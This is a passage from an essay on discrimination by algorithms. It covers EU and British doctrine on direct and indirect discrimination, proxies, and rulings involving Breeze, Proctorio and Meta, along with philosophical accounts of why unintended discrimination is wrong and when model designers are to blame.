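Courts accept many aims as legitimate, though the Court of Justice has held that a purely economic aim does not qualify. A lender that cites only its profits could therefore have trouble with the first question, but it could add that it wants to avoid lending to people who can't afford to repay. An accurate model would then satisfy the second question. The third question is usually the hardest to satisfy.

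In the earlier mortgage example, an expert's model had the same default rate as the lender's but a smaller racial gap. In the United States, the applicants have to prove that the expert's model is a workable alternative, whereas in Britain the lender has to justify using its own.

Sargeant and colleagues show how demanding this can be. They imagine a lender that hides its model's prediction from the loan officer whenever the model is too uncertain. Models tend to be less certain about groups with little past data, so officers more often have to decide those applicants' cases without a prediction, which is slower and less consistent. The lender could instead recalibrate the model or show the officer the prediction with a warning, so Sargeant and colleagues conclude that it would need substantial evidence that hiding the prediction was necessary rather than merely beneficial. The US Office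 of Legal Counsel, by contrast, would be satisfied if a model were "helpful".

Whether a court classifies a model as direct or indirect discrimination often decides the case. A lender with an accurate model and no better alternative has a good chance of defeating a claim of indirect discrimination, but will almost certainly lose if the court classifies the same model as direct discrimination.

### When a proxy is as good as the trait

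American scholars mostly assume that using a model without race or sex among its inputs cannot be disparate treatment unless somebody chose the variables to harm a group. In 2023 Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argued that this assumption fails in Europe because direct discrimination there doesn't require intent, so some algorithms can discriminate directly by accident.

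In "Directly Discriminatory Algorithms", Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth distinguish two kinds of direct discrimination. It is subjective if a protected trait influences the decision-maker's thinking, consciously or not. It is inherent if the decision-maker uses a criterion so closely tied to the trait that using the criterion amounts to using the trait. In *Dekker* (1990), for example, the Court of Justice treated a decision based on pregnancy as a decision based on sex.

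Software has no thoughts to examine, so it is hard to say what subjective discrimination would mean for it. The same three scholars and Hilde Weerts therefore concentrated on inherent discrimination in their 2024 paper. They use Tschantz's distinction between a proxy's capacity to reveal a trait and a model's use of it, and would require a claimant to show both.

#### Capacity

To be directly discriminatory in itself, a criterion must have an "inextricable link" with the protected trait. British judges look for an exact correspondence, which means that everyone the criterion disadvantages must belong to the protected group, though it need not disadvantage the whole group. Eastleigh's rule did not disadvantage men over 65, but it was still directly discriminatory.

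The Court of Justice is less strict about how exactly a criterion must match a protected characteristic. In *WABE* (2021), it held that an employer who bans all visible signs of political, philosophical or religious belief does not discriminate directly, because anyone may hold a belief. But a ban on only large, conspicuous signs can be direct discrimination, because some religions require large items such as head coverings, even though the ban would also apply to somebody wearing a large political badge.

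Weerts and colleagues think the but-for question explains most of these cases. A woman would not be pregnant but for her sex, and a Muslim woman would not wear a headscarf but for her religion. They infer that direct discrimination needs a deterministic link between the criterion and the trait, while a statistical link is enough for indirect discrimination. They acknowledge that no court has said so explicitly.

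A combination of variables can have such a link even if neither variable has it alone. Suppose a boys' school began to admit girls in a certain year. Some of its graduates are now women, and so are many older people, but everyone above a certain age who attended the school is a man. A model that rewards this combination of school and age gives that reward only to men.

To find such links, Weerts and colleagues suggest starting with statistics. In a dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, they examined a variable that describes each person's relationship to the head of the household. Its mutual information with sex was only 0.271, where they treat 1 as a perfect match. But that figure is an average across categories, and one category revealed sex almost perfectly. Of the 19,716 people listed as "husband", all but one were male. For combinations of variables, they suggest training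 a second model to predict the trait, using the same type of model as the one being tested so that it can detect the same interactions.

Statistics are only a first step in establishing an inextricable link. All 23 people in the dataset who came from Laos were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would find such a link, because the group is tiny and the Court of Justice held in *Jyske Finans* (2017) that a person's country of birth doesn't by itself establish their ethnic origin. The link between the word "husband" and being male, by contrast, holds by definition.

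#### Use

A model might contain a perfect proxy that doesn't affect its decisions, so the claimant has to show that the proxy significantly influenced the result and left them worse off. This can be fairly simple if the claimant can run the model, because they can change only the proxy and see whether a rejection becomes an acceptance. It is much harder with a photograph, because nobody can easily change the pixels that indicate skin colour without changing others.

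A trait that only forms part of the background isn't enough. Weerts and colleagues imagine an employee of a women-only gym who steals from a bag in the changing room and loses her job. A man could not have entered the room, but the gym dismissed her for theft.

### Pension age, postcode and a learned interaction

The table shows how the framework applies to the pension rule and two earlier lending examples. In one, living in a certain postcode adds 6 percentage points to an applicant's predicted risk. In the other, a decision tree has learned to reject applicants who rent or have a car loan, but not those who do both.

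| Question | Pension age | Postcode | Learned interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the criterion disadvantage only one group? | Yes: at 60 to 64, only men paid | No: 40 of the 200 residents are white | No: 50 of the 500 people rejected are in group B |
| Would the claimant have avoided it but for the trait? | Yes | Perhaps | Unknown |
| Did it significantly influence the result? | Yes | Depends on how close the applicant was to the cut-off | Yes |
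| Probable classification | Direct | Indirect, unless the lender chose the area because of its residents | Indirect |

The postcode example shows a weakness in the but-for question. A Black applicant from a segregated city might truthfully say that, but for their race, they would live somewhere else. If that were enough, many statistical proxies would become direct discrimination. Weerts and colleagues avoid this result by requiring a deterministic link, which postcodes lack because many Black applicants live elsewhere. But many Muslim women don't wear headscarves, so the line between postcodes and headscarves is less clear than "deterministic" suggests.

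The learned interaction would probably count as indirect discrimination even though it separates the groups much better than the postcode does. A larger tree might contain a branch that rejects only members of group A, which would look like an exact correspondence but could easily happen by chance. If 90 per cent of the people who fit a pattern belong to group A, a branch with ten of them has a 35 per cent chance of containing nobody else. A claimant would need to explain why the pattern picks out the group, and there is no obvious reason why a combination of renting and car loans would do so.

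### How far does direct discrimination reach?

Sargeant and colleagues accept in principle the argument that algorithms can discriminate directly, but they apply it narrowly. In their lending example, the model's uncertainty depends on the quality and quantity of the data as well as on who the applicant is. They think the link between this uncertainty and race or sex is too loose for direct discrimination, though they call the question open.

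There is good reason for caution, because if correlation were enough, lenders would lose the chance to justify almost any model. Weerts and colleagues also want to keep the two categories separate, so the disagreement is mostly about borderline cases.

The exact-correspondence test handles some of those cases badly. Suppose one lender's model rejects 500 members of group A and nobody else, while another lender's model rejects the same 500 people and one member of group B. Applied mechanically, the test leaves the first lender without a defence but lets the second try to justify its model, and one extra rejection shouldn't matter so much. Under the approach in *CHEZ*, a court would look at why each company adopted the practice and would probably treat the two lenders alike.

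### Rulings on actual algorithms

So far, courts and equality bodies have mostly treated discrimination by algorithms as indirect. An early exception in substance was a British medical school whose admissions program gave negative weights to women and non-white applicants. The programmer had wanted to make selection more consistent, but the Commission for Racial Equality still concluded that the school had discriminated illegally, as Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius recount. Because the program openly used sex and ethnicity, this would plainly be direct discrimination today.

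In 2020 an Italian court found that the delivery company Deliveroo had discriminated indirectly. Its ranking system penalised riders who missed booked shifts, whatever the reason, and so disadvantaged those who went on strike.

In 2023 Breeze, a Dutch dating app, reported itself to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an equality body whose rulings are advisory. Breeze suspected that its matching algorithm showed dark-skinned users less often than others. The algorithm used profile texts and likes, but not photographs or ethnicity, so the Institute ruled out direct discrimination but found indirect discrimination.

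De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that the finding depended on Breeze's own suspicions, which nobody had tested statistically. They think Breeze might have succeeded in justifying the effect, but it did not try. The Institute told Breeze that it was both allowed and required to correct the algorithm, and that doing so would not count as positive discrimination. An American company making the same correction would have to worry about *Ricci*.

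A month after the Breeze ruling, the Institute decided a complaint from a dark-skinned student who said the exam-monitoring software Proctorio had failed to recognise her face properly. The university that used the software won this part of the case by proving that it had not disadvantaged her compared with light-skinned students. Under these rules, a claimant needs only enough evidence for a presumption of discrimination, which the defendant then has to disprove.

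Meta failed to do so in a case about job adverts on Facebook. The campaign group Global Witness placed adverts for real jobs in several countries in 2022 and 2023 and let Facebook's algorithm choose who saw them. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that men made up 90.9 per cent of the audience for jobs such as mechanic, and women 78.6 per cent for jobs such as preschool teacher. The algorithm learns from users' clicks, so it can reinforce stereotypes without anyone at Meta intending it.

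On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by sex. It applied Dutch equal treatment law, which implements EU rules, and treated showing job adverts as a service. It also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it, according to *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, a summary by the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira.

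Meta had accepted that data on users' sex could be part of the algorithm, so a claim of direct discrimination might also have been possible. But the complainants had asked about indirect discrimination, and the ruling doesn't settle whether a direct claim would have succeeded.

The French equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* quotes it as saying that the system treats users "differently because of their gender", which sounds like direct discrimination, yet the body called it indirect. It recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report on its measures. NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* reports that Meta disagreed with the decision.

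Claimants can argue both direct and indirect discrimination in the same case. The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net (2026) did so against France's family-benefits fund over an algorithm that selects people for checks.

### What the law misses

A claimant who need not prove intent still needs evidence of an effect. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, points out that a customer refused a loan on a bank's website can't tell whether the bank refuses women more often than men, and the bank may not know either. Even with good figures, the outcome of a claim is hard to predict because justification depends on all the circumstances. A claim of direct discrimination avoids the question of justification but is harder to prove, since the claimant has to know which criteria the model used as well as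 its results.

Discrimination law does not cover every unfair model. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe Dutch insurers that charged more for car insurance if a customer's apartment number included a letter, such as 4A. Such a rule may seem arbitrary, but it is neither direct nor indirect discrimination if it affects every protected group equally.

EU law also covers fewer traits outside employment. According to Privacy Web's *Algoritmische discriminatie in Europa*, EU law offers little protection against discrimination based on disability, age, belief or sexual orientation in areas such as loans and online pricing. National law can add protection, as Britain's Equality Act does for disabled customers.

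### Are designers bound?

These laws mainly apply to people in particular roles, such as employers and service providers. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) tells employers in its guidance that they are responsible if an algorithm they use discriminates, even by accident. In the Proctorio case, the student complained about the university, not the company that made the software.

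Meta and Breeze designed their own algorithms but were liable because they used them to provide a service. These cases may still help people who want to hold designers responsible. The employers who advertised on Facebook did not choose the audience, and the Dutch Institute held Meta responsible for its own part in the process. A company that runs a screening system for employers does something similar, though its customers are employers, not applicants.

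None of these rulings decides whether a designer that only sells a model is liable. Britain's Equality Act offers two possible routes to liability, both similar to arguments in *Mobley v. Workday*. An agent who discriminates on someone else's behalf can be liable alongside them, and the Act forbids knowingly helping another person to break it. The second route would rarely apply to a designer who was unaware of the correlation. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias, but it does not give a rejected applicant a discrimination claim against them.

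For now, a claimant takes less risk by suing the deployer than the designer, even though the deployer may have had little say in the design. Zuiderveen Borgesius observed in the Council of Europe study that an organisation that starts using AI rarely makes all the important choices about the system.

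## Is unintended discrimination wrong, and is the designer to blame?

British and European judges can find that a company discriminated without deciding that anyone there behaved badly. Moral philosophers likewise separate whether an act is wrong from whether the person who did it deserves blame. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the bottle does something terrible to the patient, but nobody should blame her. Someone can also do the right thing without deserving much credit, like the person in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* who rescues a drowning swimmer in the hope of a reward.

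The lender's decision tree, which learned to reject people who rent or have a car loan, but not both, rejects 450 of the 500 applicants in group A and 50 of the 500 in group B. Suppose its designers wanted only accurate forecasts and nobody foresaw this pattern. Of the 500 people it rejects, 95 would have defaulted and 405 would have repaid, including 360 from group A. Anyone who thinks the lender wronged those 360 people has to explain how, since nobody meant to harm them.

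### Bias and disrespect

According to some theories, discrimination is wrong because of the discriminator's state of mind. Alexander (1992), in *What Makes Wrongful Discrimination Wrong?*, argued that discrimination is wrong in itself when someone acts on a false belief that certain people have less moral worth than others. The lender's designers held no such belief about group A, so on Alexander's account any wrong would have to lie in the harm they did, which he accepted as a separate ground.

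Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a Danish philosopher, doubts that the false belief matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of two scientists who perform painful experiments on animals. Suppose that animals matter as much as people, and that one scientist wrongly thinks they matter less, while the other knows they matter equally and hurts them anyway. The first scientist hardly seems more disrespectful than the second, although only the first has a false belief.

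In 2015, the legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson offered a version that avoids much of this difficulty. According to the encyclopedia, he thinks respect requires people to find out what others' interests are and give those interests equal weight when deciding what to do. Both scientists fail to do this. The lender's designers might meet this standard if they took reasonable care to learn how their model would affect people. If they never tried to find out, they might have shown disrespect without feeling any hostility.

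Well-meant exclusion is a problem for both versions. An employer who keeps women off night shifts for their own safety may regard them as equals and care a great deal about them. Under Alexander's 1992 account, nothing is wrong here apart from any harm. Under Eidelson's, the exclusion could be wrong if women's interest in deciding for themselves which risks to take counts, but then the employer's mistake is about what women's interests are, and people can make that mistake in good faith.

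Suppose a second lender uses an identical model and rejects the same people, but its designers chose the model because they despise group A. An applicant would lose as much at either lender. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon has argued that a person's reasons usually affect how we should judge the person, not whether the act was permissible, although he treats discrimination as an exception. Alexander later took the general principle to undermine the disrespect view altogether. He went further in *Is Wrongful Discrimination Really Wrong?* (2016), where he rejected every explanation he had examined, including his own, and concluded that if discrimination is wrongful, "we still don't know why it is".

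That seems too pessimistic. Suppose a manager fires a woman because he dislikes women, but she never suspects his motive and soon finds a better-paid job. Most people would still say that he wronged her, and his attitude is the obvious explanation. The case shows that a bad motive can make a harmless act wrong, but not that a good motive makes a harmful act acceptable, which the lender's designers would need to show.

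### Harm and unequal patterns

Lippert-Rasmussen explains what is wrong with discrimination by the harm it does, and gives more weight to harm to people who are already badly off, which philosophers call prioritarian weighting. Suppose a new model would approve 60 more badly-off applicants than the old one and 70 fewer well-off applicants. There would be 10 fewer loans overall, but if a loan to a badly-off person counts one and a half times as much as a loan to a well-off person, the change is equivalent to gaining 60 × 1.5 − 70 = 20 loans to well-off people.

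The designers' intentions play no part in this calculation. The lender's model is wrong if group A is badly off and another model would have done less weighted harm. If group A is rich, the same rejections matter less.

A racial gap in a model's decisions may be less important than it seems. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, argues that losing out on one benefit is not unjust if the overall distribution is fair, and that justice concerns individuals, whose situations a group average can hide. He also argues that if indirect discrimination is unjust as such, then strict equality must be the right theory of justice. That theory faces a well-known problem called levelling down. For example, a lender that approves 48 per cent of Black applicants and 64 per cent of white ones could close the gap by refusing a quarter of the white applicants it now accepts,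 which would leave nobody better off.

A theory based on effects also has to distinguish discrimination from bad luck. If the lender drew names from a hat, group A could do badly one year, but few people would call that discrimination. One answer is that the model's results aren't a matter of luck in the same way, because it will reject much the same kinds of people next year. Another relies on what "because of" means. The encyclopedia describes an explanatory view, on which someone is discriminated against because of a trait when the trait explains why they lost out, whether or not anybody had it in mind. Membership of group A wouldn't explain an unlucky draw, but it helps to explain the lender's rejections, since having exactly one of the two features predicts default only because it identifies that group.

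But an explanation can include distant causes. Eidelson points out that if a landlord turns away a tenant because of her religion, which she learned from her parents, then their teaching also explains the refusal. Nobody would say that the landlord discriminated against her because of that teaching. The explanatory view therefore needs a way to decide which explanations count.

Harm accounts also have difficulty with acts that may each do very little harm. Arneson (2006), in *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?*, discusses people who choose where to live partly out of a mild racial preference. Their choices together can do great social harm even if no single choice seems wrong. The small effect of a single choice is a good defence for a family buying one house, but a poor one for the designer of a popular model, who can affect more people than any biased recruiter could.

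Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, looks beyond disrespect and asks why accurate predictions should trouble anyone. The lender's model rejects 90 per cent of the people in group A who would have repaid, and 10 per cent of such people in group B. Eidelson observes that any algorithm designed to be right as often as possible will tend to make wrongly pessimistic predictions more often about a disadvantaged group, because more of its members have traits associated with bad outcomes.

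Eidelson answers that inequality does more damage when it falls along lines such as race. Once race correlates with success, people start using race to predict success. Members of the disadvantaged group then expect rejection and have less reason to invest in their skills, which strengthens the correlation. Segregation spreads the damage, because one person's failure also deprives relatives and neighbours of contacts they might have used. Stigma makes outsiders less sympathetic to the group. Even an all-knowing employer who picks the people who will perform best can therefore make society worse.

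If Eidelson is right, the lender has a reason to discount accurate forecasts about a disadvantaged group, whether or not anyone foresaw the interaction. This is probably the best explanation of why accuracy doesn't settle the matter, but it is mainly a complaint on behalf of society. The 50 people from group B whom the lender rejected have lost just as much whether or not their rejection contributes to a harmful pattern, yet Eidelson's argument gives them an objection only if it does.

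### Compounding an earlier injustice

On Deborah Hellman's account, individual applicants have a more personal complaint. *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman 2017) starts from a 1969 case in which a federal appeals court prohibited a seniority system that effectively kept Black workers out of a paper company's better-paid jobs. Hellman takes the case to show that a neutral rule can wrong people by worsening an earlier injustice against them.

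As Eidelson summarises the idea, someone compounds an injustice by treating it, or its effects, as a reason to do something that leaves the victim even worse off. Suppose a bank cheated a woman out of her savings, and a second bank now refuses her a loan because she has no savings. The second bank is adding to what the first bank did. Hellman (2021), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, treats this as a reason against the refusal. Other reasons can outweigh it, such as a serious risk that she won't repay.

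Hellman also distinguishes data that past injustice has made inaccurate from data that accurately record its effects. In the first case, better data help everyone. If the police arrested innocent people, for example, correcting their records makes a risk model both more accurate and fairer. But if the data accurately record what an injustice did to someone's finances, a more accurate model may carry that injustice forward more efficiently.

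Whether the lender's model compounds an injustice therefore depends on why group A defaults more often. It does if the group's members have little saved because banks refused to serve their families, but not if the reason has nothing to do with injustice. The designers' ignorance complicates this, because they never treated the combination of renting and car loans as a reason for anything. But the lender did treat the resulting scores as reasons to refuse people, so it seems fairest to say that the lender compounded the injustice without realising it.

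The account can draw strange distinctions between applicants. Suppose another woman has no savings because her parents' restaurant failed. She is as poor as the woman whose bank cheated her and just as likely to repay, but only the cheated woman can complain that a refusal compounds an injustice. The lender usually can't tell them apart, and it isn't obvious that it should try. Eidelson prefers to consider what kind of society today's decisions will produce. That approach suits a statistical model better, because a designer can measure patterns across groups but can seldom trace each applicant's history.

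### Subordination, freedom and basic goods

Sophia Moreau, a philosopher and legal scholar, thinks discrimination is a distinct wrong because it fails to treat people as equals. In *Faces of Inequality*, she discusses the opposing view, defended by Peter Westen and Joseph Raz, that it may not be a distinct wrong. Perhaps every apparent case is wrong for some other reason, such as a broken promise or a violated right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three ways in which Moreau thinks discrimination can fail to treat people as equals, none of which depends on intent.

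Discrimination can keep a group in a lower social position, with less power and credibility than others. Moreau counts seemingly neutral arrangements among the causes if they suit the dominant group and hide other people's needs. One example might be a credit model that gives full weight only to loans from mainstream banks. The lender's model contributes to group A's subordination if the group already has a lower standing, much as it would on Eidelson's view.

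Discrimination can also deny people what Moreau (2018) calls deliberative freedom, the freedom to decide where to live or work without constantly having to treat a trait such as race as a drawback. Isaiah Berlin thought that freedom and equality always potentially conflict, but in *Discrimination and Freedom* Moreau treats some discrimination as a loss of freedom in itself. This account fits a hidden interaction poorly, because members of group A can't plan around a rule that nobody knows exists. They would feel the loss only after being rejected often enough to expect further rejections.

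The third wrong is denying someone a basic good, something a person needs to be, and be seen as, a full participant in society. A refusal from one of fifty lenders may not deny anyone such a good. But if all fifty buy the same score, a low score can keep a family from owning a home. A designer who sells to the whole market is therefore more to blame than a lender that builds a model for itself.

Critics reply that the three wrongs may be one. Race has to disadvantage someone in many areas of life before it dominates their decisions, and a good is basic only if people without it have a lower standing, so the other two wrongs may reduce to subordination. A related worry is that whether a designer does wrong then depends heavily on what everyone else is doing, since the same model would be harmless in a society where group A had equal standing. This is less troubling than it sounds, because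 people should check whether circumstances make a normally harmless act dangerous, as when they light a match where there might be gas.

### Can a variable be a proxy if nobody meant it to be?

Some philosophers think the lender's model did more than produce a bad effect. If renting or having a car loan, but not both, stands in for membership in group A, then perhaps the lender decided by group membership, which would be closer to direct discrimination.

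The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson argues that a variable can stand for a protected class without anyone intending it to. The title of her paper, "The Hard Proxy Problem: Proxies Aren't Intentional, They're Intentional", uses "intentional" first to mean "deliberate" and then, in the philosophers' sense, to mean "about something", as a word or a map is. Johnson asks when a variable is "meaningfully about" a protected class. Her answer, quoted by Hellman (2025) in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, is that the variable must pick out the people it does because of a chain of causes "initiated by acts of discrimination" against that class.

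Johnson calls correlation a "red herring". Suppose that car dealers used to refuse credit to renters from group A and push expensive loans on its homeowners. That would explain why so many members of group A have exactly one of the two features, and the lender's rule would be a proxy. The rule would not be a proxy if local bus routes had caused the same pattern, even with a correlation of 0.8. A variable with no correlation today could also be a proxy, as long as past discrimination explains whom it picks out.

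Hellman's counterexample, adapted from Prince and Schwarcz, involves a life insurer and a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership seems to be a proxy for their genes, but these people would seek each other's company even if nobody had ever discriminated against them. Hellman also notes that Johnson tests her theory against cases that feel "morally dubious". If moral reactions determine which variables are proxies, Johnson can't then explain why using a variable is wrong by calling it a proxy.

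Hellman thinks the word "proxy" has several ordinary meanings, based on statistics, history or intention, and that no fact could show which is correct. She would therefore ask when we should treat a decision based on one variable as if it were based on a protected trait. The answer depends on what discrimination is. She describes Jack, who prefers a white candidate to a Black one. He sincerely rejects race as a reason but unconsciously rates the Black candidate lower because of it. If discrimination requires race to be Jack's own reason, he hasn't discriminated. Software has no reasons of its own, so on that view it could use a proxy only if a person told it to. If race only has to cause the decision, both Jack and a model can discriminate.

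The causal view has its own problem, which the philosopher Lily Hu has raised. To find out whether race caused a rejection, we have to imagine the same applicant with a different race and everything else unchanged, but it is unclear whether her ZIP code should stay the same. If it does, a model that doesn't use race gives her the same score, so race made no difference. If her ZIP code changes along with her race, her score may change too, and race may have caused the rejection. We can't choose between these without first deciding whether a rejection based on a ZIP code is a rejection based on race.

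Hellman accepts the causal view and adds a condition. She thinks the law protects traits such as race and sex because decisions based on them are more likely to demean people. A variable should therefore count as a proxy if using it sends much the same message as using the trait. Penalising graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, expresses roughly what penalising women does. A lender's use of ZIP codes is a closer case, because people associate it with the history of redlining.

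Suppose a university favours applicants whose parents didn't go to college because it wants to admit more Black and Latino students. Hellman says that parental education is not a proxy for race here, even though the university chose it for its racial effect, because the preference doesn't demean anyone in the way a racial preference might. The Justice Department disagrees. In a July 2025 memorandum, which Hellman quotes, Attorney General Pam Bondi treats neutral criteria as unlawful proxies if an institution uses them intending to favour or disfavour a protected group.

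Hellman's theory gives an even stranger result for learned interactions. The lender's rule rejects 90 per cent of group A, but it would not be a proxy in her sense because renting without a car loan has no social meaning. An employer's model that penalised 20 women for attending Wellesley would be using a proxy. The more obscure the combination a model finds, the less likely it is to count as one. Hellman can still object that the lender compounds an injustice, but her theory of proxies seems better suited to choices that people can see and interpret.

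Neither theory reduces wrongful discrimination to the use of a proxy. Hellman says only that a decision-maker that uses a proxy needs as strong a justification as it would for using the trait itself, and sometimes it will have one. A model can also treat a group badly without any proxy, as the hospital software did by predicting costs instead of illness. Tschantz concludes that "proxy discrimination" refers to several related concerns rather than one clearly defined thing. That seems right, so a judge who finds a proxy still has to ask what harm the model did and whether the company had a good reason for using the proxy.

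### Is the designer to blame?

Even if the lender did wrong group A, its designers may be blameless. People usually judge intended harm more harshly than harm that someone merely foresees. A pilot who bombs a weapons factory, knowing that some neighbours will die, is in a different moral position from one who aims at the neighbours. American constitutional law draws a similar line in *Feeney*. But the first pilot still needs a very good reason. So does a designer who releases a model despite knowing about a large disparity, and a tiny gain in accuracy wouldn't be enough.

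The lender's designers did not foresee the discrimination, so they can be accused of negligence at most. Nobody could have predicted this particular combination of variables, but anyone who trains decision trees on fifty variables should know that the trees may find combinations that separate groups, just as a driver who speeds past a school should know that a child might step into the road. The designers could have compared rejection rates by group and found rates of 90 and 10 per cent without searching through the variables.

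How much checking is enough? In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Suppose that comparing approval rates costs $20,000, that one model in twenty has a serious disparity the designers could remove, and that such a disparity costs rejected applicants $2 million. The expected loss is $100,000, so skipping the comparison is negligent. Inspecting all 19,600 combinations of three variables might cost $1 million and prevent little further harm, so the designers could reasonably leave that out. A prioritarian would increase L if the applicants were badly off.

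Philosophers disagree about whether to blame people who never thought of checking. Some hold that ignorance is an excuse unless it results from something the person knew was wrong, such as ignoring a warning. Others think that what people fail to notice can reveal whom they care about. Eidelson's account of respect supports the second view because it requires people to try to find out what others' interests are. If the designers tested whether the model would turn away profitable customers but never tested whether it would shut out group A, they have shown whose interests they were considering.

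Some harms will escape every reasonable test, such as a disparity that appears only when people use the model in a new city. Nobody deserves blame for those. But the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own should not feel and act like a bystander, and should want to do something for the family. Designers who discover such a disparity have a similar reason to repair the damage.

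Responsibility can also seem to vanish when many people build a model. Suppose one engineer supplied the data on renting, another supplied the data on car loans, a third chose a decision tree and a manager approved the result. Each choice was sensible, and none of these people knew enough to see the problem. Yet each of them made a decisive contribution, because the gap would have disappeared if either of the first two engineers had left out their data, or if the third had chosen a regression that only adds up the two features.

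Blame should therefore depend on who was responsible for checking the finished model. If the manager had that job and didn't do it, the manager is to blame. If the company gave nobody the job, the people who run the company are to blame. When a vendor sells a model to many employers, the vendor should usually check it, because it has far more results to examine than any one employer.

### Liability without fault, or a duty to look?

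A court can hold someone liable without blaming them. For example, many legal systems hold manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they took all reasonable care. In *Wrongs, group disadvantage, and the legitimacy of indirect discrimination law*, Khaitan and Steel (2018) ask whether liability for indirect discrimination is more like negligence law or an affirmative action programme. A designer who looked carefully for disparities should not be liable if it resembles negligence, but that care is irrelevant if the purpose of liability is to redistribute opportunities.

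The table applies the moral accounts to that choice. Their authors don't all draw these legal conclusions.

| What makes discrimination wrong | Would it support liability without fault? | Would it support a duty to look for disparities? |
|---|---|---|
| A false belief that some people are worth less | No | Only if that belief is why nobody looked |
| Failure to give people's interests equal weight | No | Yes |
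| Harm, especially to the badly off | Yes, if such a law does more good than harm | Yes, if looking prevents enough harm |
| Inequality that follows lines such as race | Yes | Yes |
| Compounding an earlier injustice | Yes, but only for disparities that injustice caused | Yes, since designers can't avoid what they don't know about |
| Subordination, or denial of freedom or basic goods | Yes, if the loss is serious enough | Yes |

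Only Alexander's original account, which he has since abandoned, gives a designer little reason to check a model for discriminatory effects. The case for a duty to check therefore doesn't depend on settling the dispute about what makes discrimination wrong, which makes it stronger than the case for liability without fault.

Liability without fault can take a weaker or a stronger form. Eidelson notes that some rules against indirect discrimination require a company to show only that its practice serves its ordinary goals best. A lender with the most accurate available model would satisfy such a rule. Stricter rules also require the benefit to justify the harm to the group. Eidelson's argument about patterned inequality supports the stronger form, since it applies even to a perfectly accurate model. Harm accounts might favour either form, depending on whether lenders respond by improving their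 models or by lending less.

A practical argument also favours liability without fault. Rejected applicants can rarely find out what tests a designer ran, so they would have trouble proving negligence. A designer who must pay for unjustified disparities, whether or not anyone can prove carelessness, has a reason to look for them. The drawback is that courts would call it "discrimination" even when the designer had done everything reasonable to avoid it, and most people hear that word as an accusation.
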